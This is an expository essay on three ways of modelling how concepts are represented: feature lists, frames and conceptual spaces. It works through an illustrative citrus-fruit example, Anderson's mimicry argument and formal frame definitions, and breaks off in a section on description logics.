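# Feature lists, frames and conceptual spaces as models of how concepts are represented

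## What a model of concepts has to explain

A concept is a mental or machine representation that lets a system sort things and draw inferences about them. A person who has the concept *lemon* can pick the lemons out of a bowl of mixed fruit, expect a sour taste before cutting one open, and understand the phrase "green lemon" the first time they hear it. Most cognitive scientists accept that people have such representations but disagree about their form. Three models recur in the literature. A feature list models a concept as a set of properties with no further structure among them, so that *lemon* is "yellow", "sour" and "medium-sized". A frame models a concept as a set of attributes with values (COLOUR: yellow, TASTE: sour), adds constraints on which values can occur together, and allows a value to have attributes of its own. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*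 (Gärdenfors, 2004) describes the third model, the conceptual space, which is built from quality dimensions (scales such as sourness or pitch) and represents individual things as points and concepts as regions. A similar question now arises about artificial neural networks, which learn to sort images or continue texts without anyone writing down their concepts.

### Concepts, categories and features

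Medin and Rips report in *Concepts and Categories* general agreement that a concept is a mental representation that picks out a category, but say that beyond a few such facts the matter is "up for grabs". A category is the set of things in the world to which the concept applies. What people believe about a category does not always match what they place in it. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho give the example of whales and dolphins, which people count as mammals despite crediting them with many of the features of fish, such as swimming, living in the ocean and having fins.

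In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish between a concept applying to a thing and a person judging that it applies. An unripe lemon is a lemon even if every shopper takes it for a lime. The models compared here mainly describe how people make such judgments. Laurence and Margolis also distinguish concepts from complete thoughts, which have concepts as their parts. On their usage, *lemon* and *green lemon* are both concepts, but "this lemon is green" is a complete thought.

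Sorting alone does not show that a system has a concept. Hampton (1997), in *Psychological representations of concepts*, observes that water responds differently to temperatures above and below 0°C, and so categorizes them in a thin sense, but nobody would say that water has a concept of its freezing point. The same sorting can come from extensive knowledge or from a simple mechanism, and an observer who sees only the sorting cannot tell which. A psychologist can at least ask people how they did it.

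A feature is a property that someone takes a thing to have or lack, such as "sour". Laurence and Margolis note that some writers use the word only for primitive sensory components, while others use it for any component of a concept. Features may have different weights, so that sourness can count for more than size when someone decides whether a fruit is a lemon.

Members of a category also differ in typicality, which is how good an example of the category people judge them to be. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured it in 1975 by asking people to rate instances on a seven-point scale, from 1 for highly typical to 7 for not a member at all. A prototype is the most typical or central case, which may be a real individual or an average that matches no individual exactly. Hampton warns that psychologists have used the word both for a set of attributes, of which a member must have enough, and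 for a central point in a space of similarities, to which a member must lie close enough. Researchers can always restate the attribute version in terms of similarity, but they cannot always do the reverse. For example, some experiments have used random dot patterns as artificial prototypes. Other patterns deviate from these prototypes by degrees, but no convenient list of attributes describes them. Saying that a concept has a prototype therefore does not settle whether people represent it as a list or a space.

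### Three citrus fruits and an unripe lemon

We can rate three familiar fruits from 0 to 10 for greenness, sourness and size, then write the same knowledge in each format. The ratings are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Fruit | Greenness | Sourness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Lime | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Orange | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Unripe lemon (to be classified) | 7 | 8 | 5 |

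The unripe lemon has the same sourness and size ratings as the ripe lemon, but their greenness ratings differ by five points. It differs from the lime by only one point on every scale. The example stipulates that the fruit is a lemon, but it is unclear how a system would classify it using only these ratings and whatever it had learned about the other three fruits.

The table simplifies the problem by giving every model the same three scales. In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors makes a similar complaint about programs that learn by combining ready-made predicates, because much of the learning has already happened by the time someone has chosen the predicates. Psychologists accept a similar compromise in the laboratory. According to Goldstone and colleagues, at least 30 studies have used the same artificial arrangement of nine objects in two categories that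 vary on four two-valued dimensions, with materials ranging from geometric forms to yearbook photographs. Such materials are unfamiliar and easy to control, but everyday concepts may not follow the same principles.

### Four tasks

People use concepts to judge how similar things are. In an example from Gärdenfors, they say that a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn. A model of concepts has to at least rank similarities in this way. It also has to let the ranking change with the purpose. Goldstone and colleagues remark that children and jewellery have little in common until someone thinks of things to remove from a burning house, when they become similar.

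Deciding whether something belongs to a category is a separate task from judging similarity, though similarity often guides it. The decision may be a plain yes or no, but a model should also account for differences in typicality, cases on which people hesitate, and decisions that go against appearances. In experiments that Goldstone and colleagues describe, people heard a story about an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had the internal organs of a skunk, skunk parents and skunk offspring. They often classified it as a skunk. A model that represents only appearance would get this wrong, and so might one that represents only properties like the greenness, sourness and size of a fruit.

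Once someone has categorized a thing, they can use the concept to infer properties they have not observed. A person who is told that a wrapped fruit is a lemon expects it to be sour. These inferences depend on regularities in the world. Among animals, flying tends to go with laying eggs and having a beak; among fruits, ripeness and colour vary together. A concept that covered peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr would be nearly useless, because membership would predict almost nothing. Inference also requires things of a concept that sorting does not. Goldstone and colleagues cite Yamauchi and Markman's finding that people form different categories when they try to maximize inferences than when they try to divide objects into clearly separate groups.

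Finally, a model has to explain how people combine concepts. Someone who knows *green* and *lemon* can understand "green lemon" without having seen one. They may well expect the fruit to be hard and unripe too, which the simplest account would not explain, because it replaces the lemon's usual colour and changes nothing else. Combinations can even acquire properties that neither part usually has, as when people judge wooden spoons to be fairly large for spoons. A model therefore has to explain both how the parts guide the meaning of the whole and where the additional expectations come from.

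### Format and process

A representational format is the form in which a system holds information, and a process is what the system does with that information, including encoding a stimulus, comparing it with others and producing an answer. A format predicts behaviour only when combined with a process, so models with different formats can explain the same result. Suppose people were slower to tell the unripe lemon from a lime than from an orange. A defender of conceptual spaces could say that the lemon and lime are closer together in the space and that nearby points take longer to separate, while a defender of feature lists could say that people check features one at a time until they find a mismatch, which takes longer when two things share more features.

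Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, turned this observation into a formal argument. His subject was a dispute over whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as propositions, that is, as abstract statements that can be true or false. A complete model, in his scheme, joins a theory of representation (the possible representations and the way the system encodes stimuli) to a theory of the processes that operate on those representations. It has four components:

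- a set of possible internal representations;
- an encoding process *E*, which turns a stimulus into a representation;
- a transformation *T*, which turns one representation into another;
- a decoding process *D*, which turns a representation into a response.

Take a rival model whose representations have a different format. Suppose that a one-to-one mapping *f* carries each representation in the first model to a counterpart in the second, and that a computable inverse, *f*⁻¹, carries it back. A theorist can then equip the rival with these processes, reading each product from right to left:

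*E*\* = *f E*  *T*\* = *f T f*⁻¹  *D*\* = *D f*⁻¹

If *T* turns representation *I*₁ into *I*₂, then *T*\* turns *f*(*I*₁) into *f*(*I*₂) by translating *f*(*I*₁) back into *I*₁, applying *T*, and translating the result forward again. *D*\* then gives the same response as *D*. The rival model goes through the same sequence of steps, so it can match reaction times as well as answers, assuming it runs fast enough to fit in the translations.

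In the fruit example, *f* might turn the point (7, 8, 5) into a list of three labels, "greenness-7", "sourness-8" and "size-5". Any calculation on points can also be done on labels by reading off the numbers, calculating with them, and writing the answer back as labels. The two systems would therefore give the same results for every fruit in the bowl.

This construction looks contrived, and Anderson offered it only as proof that a mimicking process exists. He thought that in practice one can usually find a simpler process. His example was an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture-like model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's propositional model, the mind holds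 a description of the letter's lines and angles, and changes the stated orientation in equally small steps. A more tilted letter needs more steps in either model. Anderson thought that changing a number gradually was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture gradually.

People may respond as though they had an average lemon in mind without having stored one, because the process of retrieval could produce the average. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) simulated a memory that stores only a separate trace of each experience. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns their summed content. Given the name of a category, the simulation returned a prototype that it had never stored. Jones (2018) describes models of word meaning in which abstraction likewise occurs at retrieval instead of during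 learning.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions, and listed among the fallacies the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. Anderson's argument does depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose a feature list records only whether a fruit is green, with the cutoff at 5. The lime's 8 and the unripe lemon's 7 both become "green", and no later process can recover the difference from that entry. Anderson acknowledged that his theorem does not cover formats that discard different information, and researchers can use behaviour to tell such formats apart.

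Even where the guarantee holds, data can refute a particular pairing of format and process, together with every pairing equivalent to it, so Anderson did not conclude that models are untestable. For choosing between pairings that fit equally well, he considered criteria such as parsimony, which counts against a theory that needs a new adjustment for each awkward result, and efficiency. The programming language INTERLISP, for example, had arrays and strings as well as lists because some computations on lists were severely inefficient, although lists could have held the same information. Anderson found that parsimony favoured a single code for all knowledge, while efficiency favoured three.

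It helps to compare models of concepts on several tasks at once, because a theorist can usually adjust a process until a format fits one set of similarity judgements. It is harder to make the same format also account for membership, inference and combination while keeping the processes simple.

### Storing a format and describing with one

Saying that concepts "are" frames or regions can mean that a mind or network stores its concepts in that format, or only that the format is a useful description of what the system does. These claims are easily confused, and the first is stronger. Barsalou makes the stronger claim in *Frames, Concepts, and Conceptual Fields*, where he proposes that frames provide "the fundamental representation of knowledge in human cognition". Gärdenfors is more cautious about conceptual spaces, which he presents primarily as a tool for constructing representations in artificial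 systems, though he believes that they also make some sense of biological ones. The table of fruit might predict quite well how a greengrocer sorts citrus, but that would not show that she has a table of numbers in her head.

The stronger claim has more than one reading. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two ways for a concept to have structure. On the containment model, *sour* is part of *lemon*, so nobody can think of a lemon without activating *sour*. On the inferential model, a person who has the concept *lemon* is disposed to infer that a lemon is sour, but may think of lemons without thinking of sourness. "Yellow, sour, medium-sized" could therefore be a list of parts or a list of inferences. One format also need not serve for everything. Goldstone and colleagues cite an experiment by Posner and Keele in which people first held a letter in a detailed perceptual code, then shifted within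 two seconds to a more abstract code common to "A" and "a".

One way to find out what a system stores is to look inside it. Anderson thought that direct observation of the brain would in principle settle the dispute over images, but he wrote in 1978 that no neuroscientist had made such an observation. Evidence that the two halves of the brain specialize in different tasks could not settle it, since the right half might store propositions about visual things. In an artificial network, a researcher can record the activity of every unit, but interpreting that activity remains difficult. Gärdenfors noted of earlier networks that one may know that a network has learned to categorize its input correctly and still be unable to describe what it represents. A researcher can also alter the network. If it stores greenness separately from sourness, it should be possible to change how it represents greenness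 without changing its judgements of sourness.

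## Feature lists

Feature-list models use one of two rules to decide whether something belongs to a concept. The classical rule requires it to have every feature on the list, while the weighted rule requires only enough of them. Both rules use the same kind of list, so they share most of its weaknesses.

### Necessary and sufficient features

On the classical view of concepts, which Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace to Aristotle, a feature list works as a definition. Each feature is necessary (every member of the category has it), and the features are jointly sufficient (anything that has them all is a member). For example, a figure is a square if and only if it is closed and has four sides, equal sides and equal angles.

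The features are binary, so a thing either has a feature or lacks it. Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be 1 if thing *x* has feature *i*, and 0 if it does not. For a concept *C* with *n* defining features, the classical rule is:

*x* belongs to *C* if and only if *f*₁(*x*) = 1 and *f*₂(*x*) = 1 and … and *f*ₙ(*x*) = 1

The usual example is *bachelor*. Hampton reports that in 1963 Katz and Fodor gave it the features human (+), adult (+), male (+) and married (–). The minus sign means that a bachelor must lack the feature. Counting "not married" as a feature instead leaves the formula unchanged.

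A feature can be shared by every member of a category without being necessary. Smith and Medin imagine that no bachelor wears a wedding band. "Wears no wedding band" and "unmarried" would then both be true of every bachelor, but only "unmarried" would be part of what it is to be a bachelor. Observing bachelors would not reveal this difference, so whoever writes the feature list must already know it.

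The classical view usually adds that features are nested. If *D*(*C*) is the set of defining features of *C*, and *X* is a kind of *Y*, then:

*D*(*Y*) ⊆ *D*(*X*)

A subordinate concept inherits every defining feature of its superordinate and adds some of its own. *Man* has the features human, adult and male, and *bachelor* adds "not married", so the two lists are enough to show that every bachelor is a man. Inheritance also saves space, because a memory organized this way can store "has kidneys" once, with *mammal*, and retrieve it for cats and spaniels.

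Collins and Quillian based a model of human memory on such a hierarchy in 1969, and found that people took longer to verify a sentence when its two terms were further apart in it. Hampton describes later results that do not fit the model. People were quicker to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that it is a bird, although *bird* should be closer to *chicken*. In one of Hampton's own experiments, people agreed that chairs are furniture and that car seats are chairs, but would not accept that car seats are furniture. If each concept inherited all the features of the one above it, car seats would have every feature needed to be furniture.

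Defining features have also proved hard to find. In 1979 Hampton interviewed people about eight categories, including fruit, fish and furniture, and asked which features mattered to the definition. A second group judged which items had those features, and a third judged which items belonged to each category. For most of the categories, no combination of required features separated the members from the non-members. Some features, such as "living", were too general, and others, such as "tastes sweet" for fruit, were true of many members but not all.

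Smith and Medin accept that failures like this are serious, but they point out that the concept may have defining features that nobody has found yet. Researchers may have looked too much at perceptible features and too little at abstract or functional ones. This is a fair defence, but the classical view still lacks a working list of defining features for most everyday concepts.

### Weights and thresholds

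The classical rule also excludes concepts with alternative conditions. A strike in baseball can be called or swinging, so neither feature is necessary. A weighted list can handle such cases. It gives each feature a weight *w*ᵢ and sets a threshold θ for the total:

*x* belongs to *C* if and only if *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*) ≥ θ

Suppose *lemon* has weights of 3 for "sour", 2 for "yellow" and 1 for "medium-sized", with a threshold of 4. A ripe lemon scores 6. An unripe lemon loses the two points for colour but still passes with 4. A yellow, medium-sized fruit that is not sour scores 3 and fails. Sourness is still necessary on this list because the other weights add up to less than the threshold.

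The classical rule is a special case in which every weight is 1 and the threshold is *n*. With the same weights and a threshold of 1, any single feature is enough, as with the baseball strike. The everyday categories that Rosch and Mervis studied in 1975 fall between these extremes, since their members resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature.

Each feature adds the same amount to a weighted sum regardless of which other features are present, and this limits the categories the rule can define. Suppose a category includes things that have both of two features or neither, but not things with only one. A thing with neither feature scores 0, so the threshold must be 0 or lower. A thing with only one feature must score below the threshold, so both weights must be negative. A thing with both features then scores even lower, and the rule wrongly excludes it.

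People can learn categories that a sum of matching features cannot separate. Hampton describes an experiment by Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) in which people learned two artificial groupings. The grouping that such a sum could separate was no easier to learn than the one it could not. For familiar concepts, Hampton and colleagues found in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* that the effects of features added up for artefacts, but for biological kinds the influence of one feature depended on the others. A weighted sum may therefore suit artefacts better than plants and animals.

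### Where the lists come from

Psychologists usually obtain feature lists by asking people to write them, and they call the results feature norms. The most widely used set comes from McRae, Cree, Seidenberg and McNorgan (2005), who collected features of 541 concrete things, both living and non-living, from about 725 people. In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) explain how McRae's team turned the answers into lists. Thirty people described each concept, and the team kept a feature only if at least five of them gave it. The team also merged different wordings of the same feature and split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also yielded "has wheels".

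Devereux and colleagues then collected their own norms in Britain. For the 415 concepts in both sets, McRae's lists averaged 12.2 features and the British lists 14.4, leaving out labels such as "is a bird". The British answers for *turtle* show what people tend to mention. Of the thirty participants, twenty-three wrote that a turtle has a shell and eight that it is green. Two were counted as listing "has a head" because they had written that the head is small.

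People may know a feature that is missing from the norms, as everyone knows that turtles have heads. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, discuss several reasons for such gaps. People tend to list what distinguishes one thing from another, and few of the features they produce are true of a large number of things. They also leave out what is hard to put into words. It is easy to write that people use a door, harder to describe exactly where the handle is, and harder still to describe how most animals move. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* notes that people readily say that scissors cut but tend not to mention the handles.

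The choice of concepts also affects the norms. *Dandelion* was the only flower in McRae's set, which made "is a flower" seem unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers to avoid this. McRae's norms cover only concrete words. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* later reported features for 550 words, 177 of them abstract.

Norms are therefore better evidence of what people can readily say about a concept than of how they store it. Kremer and Baroni, following Barsalou, suggest that people listing features first imagine the thing as a whole and then describe what they imagined, so the list is a temporary product of the task. People also do not seem to keep definitions separate from other knowledge. In an unpublished study by Barsalou that Hampton mentions, one group listed only the most defining attributes of a class and another listed anything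 they associated with it, however loosely. The two sets of attributes did not reliably differ.

### The relations a list already contains

Although a feature list looks like a bare set of words, anyone who uses one relies on relations that the list does not state. Barsalou and Hale identified these relations in a 1993 chapter, which Zenker (2014), in *From Features via Frames to Spaces*, summarizes. Applied to fruit and bachelors, the main ones are:

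- Truth: "sour" on the list for *lemon* means that it is true of a lemon that it is sour.
- Aspect: sourness is one aspect of the lemon, along with its colour and size.
- Conjunction: the features belong together, so a lemon is yellow *and* sour *and* medium-sized.
- Implication: because *bachelor* includes the features of *man*, being a bachelor implies being a man.

Lists also support predictions. In Zenker's example, two binary features, alcohol and carbon dioxide, are enough to distinguish champagne, vodka, fruit juice and soda water. Someone who knows that a drink contains alcohol can predict that its drinkers will probably need a designated driver. Barsalou and Hale also found "or" and "compensates" among the relations in feature-based models. In a weighted list, for example, sourness can compensate for the absence of yellow.

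These relations make lists more capable than they first appear, but they are very general. Conjunction, for instance, joins "yellow" to "sour" in the same way that it joins "yellow" to "green".

### What a list leaves out

A plain list cannot show that "red" and "green" are both colours. Zenker calls the missing relation "type" (green is a type of colour, as square is a type of shape). Without it, a list can describe a uniformly coloured fruit as both red and green. A theorist could add a rule against each impossible pair, but eleven colour words would need 55 such rules. It would be simpler to state once that they are all colours and that a uniform surface has only one, but a plain list does not contain statements about how features are related.

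Collecting feature norms can make this problem worse. McRae's team split the answer "is green or red" into "is green" and "is red". Both features then appear on the same list, where they look as if they are true together.

Feature lists also don't order values. If "small", "medium" and "large" are three separate features of fruit, "small" differs from "medium" as much as it differs from "large". People know that medium lies between the other two, but they can't get that knowledge from the list.

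Feature lists also leave out how features depend on one another. A list for *bird* might contain "has wings" and "flies", but, as Hampton points out, people also know that a bird uses its wings to fly. The list would be the same if the wings were only for display and the bird flew by some other means. Smith and Medin note that features are independent under the basic assumptions of the classical view. They think this may be adequate for words such as "mother" and "son", where sex and age combine freely, but not for animal concepts, where being animate implies being alive.

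It is also unclear which features belong on a list. Zenker observes that the choice can always be seen as a convention that depends on the context. For example, alcohol and carbon dioxide are useful features for sorting drinks but not fruit. A poor choice can have absurd results. If *man* is defined as a rational animal with two legs, a Paralympic athlete may not count as a man. Hampton raises a related worry about circularity. Birds have a particular kind of head, so someone may already need the concept *bird* to apply the feature "head" correctly. Frames and conceptual spaces do not entirely avoid the problem of choosing features, since someone has to choose their attributes or dimensions too.

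### The citrus fruits as lists

We can turn the ratings of the citrus fruits into binary features by counting a fruit as green, sour or large if its rating on that scale is above 5.

| Fruit | Green | Sour | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lime | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unripe lemon | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unripe lemon and the lime now have the same value for every *f*ᵢ, so they receive the same total under any choice of weights. The rule will therefore classify both fruits as lemons or neither, whatever the threshold.

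A defender of feature lists can blame this on a crude list. Moving the cutoff slightly, so that a size rating of 5 counts as large, separates the unripe lemon, rated 5, from the lime, rated 4. But the unripe lemon then differs from both the lime and the ripe lemon by one feature, so the list gives no reason to group it with either.

A finer list would do better. We could replace "green" with ten features, "greenness above 0", "greenness above 1" and so on up to "greenness above 9", and do the same for sourness and size. Alternatively, we could give every rating a label of its own, such as "greenness-7". Both lists preserve the original ratings exactly, but they give different answers when we count the features that one fruit has and another lacks:

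| How the ratings become features | Differences between unripe and ripe lemon | Differences between unripe lemon and lime |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Ten cuts on each scale | 5 | 3 |
| A label for each rating | 2 | 6 |

With the same ratings, the unripe lemon is closer to the lime if we use ten cuts, but closer to the ripe lemon if we use separate labels. With separate labels, the two lemons match exactly on sourness and size, while a greenness of 7 has no more in common with 8 than with 2. Different weights, or a more elaborate measure such as Tversky's contrast model, could change the result again, but researchers would still have to justify that choice.

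Using ten cuts on each scale also lengthens the list from three features to thirty. Thirty features allow more than a billion combinations, but only 1,331 of these correspond to possible ratings. For example, the plain list allows a fruit to have a greenness above 7 but not above 6, which is impossible. Excluding such combinations would take 27 further rules, nine for each scale, to put the cuts in order.

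A better feature, such as "grew on a lemon tree", would separate the two fruits at once, but only for someone who can already recognize a lemon tree. We also chose that feature knowing which answer we wanted.

Another possible reply is that a learner could discover the extra rules from examples, so nobody would have to write them. If "greenness above 7" never occurs without "greenness above 6", a system that tracks which features occur together can learn to expect the second whenever it finds the first. Devereux and colleagues describe models of conceptual knowledge that rely on how often features co-occur. But these statistics depend on how the features are written. If a list gives a fruit both "is green" and "is red" because the fruit comes in either colour, a learner that counts co-occurrences will take this as evidence that the two colours go together.

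## Frames

Frames began in artificial intelligence as a way for programs to store knowledge about familiar situations, and psychologists later adapted them as a model of concepts. Unlike a feature list, a frame treats "green" as a value of the attribute COLOUR, so it can represent the fact that a fruit that is green all over cannot also be red all over.

### Slots, defaults and inheritance

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) complained that most theories in artificial intelligence and psychology built knowledge out of pieces too small and unconnected to explain how quickly people think. He proposed a larger unit, the frame, which is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. When people meet a new situation, they retrieve a whole frame from memory and change the details to fit.

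The top of the frame holds whatever is always true of the situation. Lower down are slots, which Minsky also called terminals, for details that differ from case to case. A birthday-party frame might have slots for the host, the cake and the presents. Each slot can set conditions on its filler (the host must be a person), and other conditions can relate the fillers of several slots. The filler is usually a smaller frame, so the cake could have slots of its own. Slots normally start with default values, assumptions that the system drops when it has better information. For example, someone who hears about a birthday party can assume that there was a cake.

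A matching process then tries to fill the slots with what the person or program observes. If the observations do not meet the slots' conditions, how the match failed can help select a different frame.

Minsky's first worked example was a cube. A viewer sees two of its side faces, A on the left and B on the right, then moves to the right, so that A disappears and a new face, C, comes into view. A program that analysed the scene from scratch would lose A, work out B again and describe C. Minsky instead gave each viewpoint its own frame and let the frames share slots. A program using these frames moves B to the left-face slot of the second frame and keeps A in a slot for a hidden face. If the viewer returns to the first position, the program can restore the first frame without analysing the image again.

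Minsky admitted that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them. His proposal was therefore closer to a plan for a theory than to a model that an experiment could refute.

Later frame languages arranged frames in hierarchies. Monmouth University's *Intelligent Systems Lecture Notes* distinguish generic frames, which describe kinds, from individual frames, which describe single instances. An "is-a" slot links each frame to the one above it. To find the taste of a particular lemon, a program looks in that lemon's own TASTE slot. If the slot is empty, the program follows the is-a link to the generic lemon frame, and then to the frame for citrus fruit, until it finds a value. Because the program uses the first value it finds, one lemon can be green even though the generic frame has "yellow" as the default, an exception that the classical view of concepts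 does not allow.

Overriding causes problems when a frame has more than one parent, because the parents' defaults can conflict. A candied lemon is both a lemon, with the default taste "sour", and a piece of confectionery, with the default taste "sweet". The hierarchy does not determine which default applies, so the program needs a further rule to choose between them.

### From a feature list to a frame

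Barsalou's 1992 chapter in *Frames, Fields, and Contrasts* turned frames into a general theory of human concepts. A year later, Barsalou and Hale described how to turn feature lists into frames, and Zenker summarizes the process in steps. A feature list for *lemon* that contains "yellow", "sour" and "medium-sized" can illustrate these steps.

The first step is to treat each feature as the value of an attribute. "Yellow" becomes a value of COLOUR, "sour" a value of TASTE and "medium-sized" a value of SIZE. This supplies the "type" relation that a plain list lacks. It also means that a single rule, that an attribute has only one value at a time, makes all the colours mutually exclusive.

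Barsalou thought there was good evidence for this step, some of it from animals. In one kind of experiment, an animal sees shapes that vary in colour and form, and learns that blue signals a reward and yellow does not. The experimenter then sets a second problem with new stimuli. If the animal had learned only about blue, its training should not help it with other colours. If it had learned that colour matters, a second problem about colour should be easier than one about form. Barsalou regarded the large literature on such transfer as compelling evidence that animals use attributes with values.

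He also pointed out that psychologists had been using frames without discussing them. In a typical experiment on artificial categories, every object has a colour, a shape, a size and a position, and people learn which values go with which category. Since all the objects share the same attributes, researchers cannot use the experiment to study how people learn which attributes a thing has. Outside the laboratory, people have to learn this too, because different kinds of things have different attributes. Cars have engines and transmissions, while dogs have fur and temperaments.

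The second step allows an attribute to have more than two values, so that SIZE can be small, medium or large. The third step adds two kinds of relation, structural invariants and constraints. A structural invariant relates attributes in a way that rarely changes from one instance to the next. For example, a bird's legs do not attach to its neck, and someone who denied this would seem not to understand what a bird is. A constraint relates values, which change between instances. In Zenker's example, a person who is heavy for their height is unlikely to be skinny.

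The parts of a frame can have frames of their own. A lemon has a peel, the peel has a colour and a thickness, and the colour could have a hue and a brightness. Anyone who notices a new way in which lemon peels differ can add an attribute for it, so there is no natural place to stop, and every published frame is partial. Barsalou thought that the attributes people choose depend on their "goals, experience and intuitive theories".

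Barsalou also expected frames to change with context. Tweney (2006), reviewing a book that applies these frames to the history of science, gives the example of blueberries. Their colour may matter little in a conversation about vitamins but a good deal to someone designing a cereal box.

Zenker notes that a frame whose attributes each have only two values, with no relations between them, is a feature list. Any advantage that frames have over lists must therefore come from allowing more values or from adding relations.

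### Attributes as functions

Petersen (2007), in *Representation of Concepts as Frames*, gave Barsalou's idea a mathematical definition. A frame is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arcs. The nodes stand for the thing described, its parts and their properties, and each arc carries the name of an attribute. Formally, a frame is a tuple *F* = (*Q*, *q̄*, δ, θ, ≠), where:

- *Q* is a finite set of nodes;
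- *q̄* is the central node, which stands for whatever the frame is about;
- δ takes an attribute and a node and returns the node that is the attribute's value;
- θ gives every node a type, such as *lemon* or *green*;
- ≠ marks pairs of nodes that must stand for different things.

The arcs must join all the nodes into one connected graph. δ can be undefined for some pairs of node and attribute, since a colour, for example, has no peel.

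Petersen's main example is a lollipop with a round red body and a long green stick. The lollipop's node has a BODY arc and a STICK arc. The body and the stick each have a PRODUCER arc, and both lead to the same factory node. The graph records that one factory made both parts, and excludes a lollipop with a body from Belgium and a stick from Canada. A feature list with "body made in a factory" and "stick made in a factory" would fit either case.

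Because δ is a function, an attribute gives a thing at most one value. In 1975, the computer scientist William Woods asked which relations should count as attributes. Under his test, quoted by Petersen (2013) in *Attribute und Werte*, *Y* is the value of attribute *A* for *X* if we can say that *Y* is the *A* of *X*. Six feet is the height of John, so HEIGHT is an attribute. If John hit Mary, we cannot say that Mary is "the hit of John", so HIT is an ordinary relation.

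Some useful relations, such as BROTHER, cannot be attributes because they can have several values. A person may have three brothers. Petersen instead builds the concept from attributes that have only one value, such as MOTHER and FATHER. In the resulting frame, a brother is a male person whose MOTHER and FATHER arcs lead to the same two parents as another person's.

The linguist Sebastian Löbner draws a much stronger conclusion in his chapter of *Meaning, Frames, and Conceptual Representation* (2015), a volume edited by Gamerschlag, Gerland and colleagues. He argues that if Barsalou is right that all human concepts are frames, and attributes are functions, then people represent everything in terms of functions. He takes these functions to be structures in the brain, and accepts that languages differ widely in how many of them they have words for. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test with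 vocabulary, because people may have a function that their language has no word for.

Petersen had access to more than a hundred frames that about twenty people had drawn for various words. None contained a loop, a path of arcs from a node back to itself, although concepts such as *narcissist* would need one. Like feature norms, these drawings are evidence of what people can produce when asked for a particular format.

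Petersen's types form a hierarchy with stricter inheritance than frame languages that allow defaults. A subtype inherits the restrictions on its supertype's attributes and may only tighten them. In her example, every object has a SHAPE, and the type *apple* restricts it to *round*, so no apple can have a different shape.

### The unripe lemon as a frame

The frame for our unripe lemon has a central node of type *lemon* with four arcs. RIPENESS leads to *unripe* and SIZE to the rating 5. PEEL leads to a node for the peel, which has a COLOUR arc leading to a greenness of 7. FLESH leads to a node for the flesh, which has a TASTE arc leading to a sourness of 8. In Petersen's notation, the peel's colour is δ(COLOUR, δ(PEEL, *q̄*)).

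If the type *lemon* required a yellow peel, a green, unripe fruit could not be a lemon. Making "yellow" a default would allow "green" to replace it, but would not explain why, and "blue" could replace it just as easily. A constraint that links color to ripeness is more informative. For example, a lemon's greenness could be about 2 if its RIPENESS is *ripe* and about 7 if it is *unripe*. A green peel then no longer counts against the fruit being a lemon, but a blue one still does.

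We can add up the differences in greenness, sourness and size between the unripe lemon and the values that each frame leads us to expect:

| Frame | Greenness | Sourness | Size | Total difference from the unripe lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, if ripe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Lemon, if unripe | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Lime | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Orange | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

Taking ripeness into account changes the best match from lime to lemon. The perfect score is less impressive because we set the expected greenness to 7 after seeing the fruit. A real learner would have to discover the constraint by watching lemons ripen, and would need some other sign that this fruit is unripe, such as its hardness. Otherwise it could assume unripeness whenever that made the lemon frame fit, and might classify an actual lime as a lemon. A fair test would also need entries for unripe limes and oranges.

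A defender of feature lists could add "unripe" to the list and a rule that unripe lemons are green. That would work equally well, but the rule is a constraint, and a list with constraints is partly a frame.

### KL-ONE and description logics

According to *FRL*, an entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages, Minsky's frames influenced the Frame Representation Language (FRL), which MIT built on LISP and used in a scheduling program called NUDGE. FRL influenced KL-ONE, which Brachman and Schmolze described in 1985. KL-ONE was the ancestor of the description logics, a family of languages for describing concepts precisely so that a program called a reasoner can work out what follows.

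Suppose we enter two statements about citrus fruit:

Lemon ⊑ Citrus ⊓ ∃taste.Sour

SourCitrus ≡ Citrus ⊓ ∃taste.Sour

Here ⊓ means "and", and ∃taste.Sour describes anything with a sour taste. The statement about Lemon therefore means that every lemon is a citrus fruit with a sour taste. The statement about SourCitrus is a definition, so SourCitrus covers all citrus fruits with a sour taste and nothing else.

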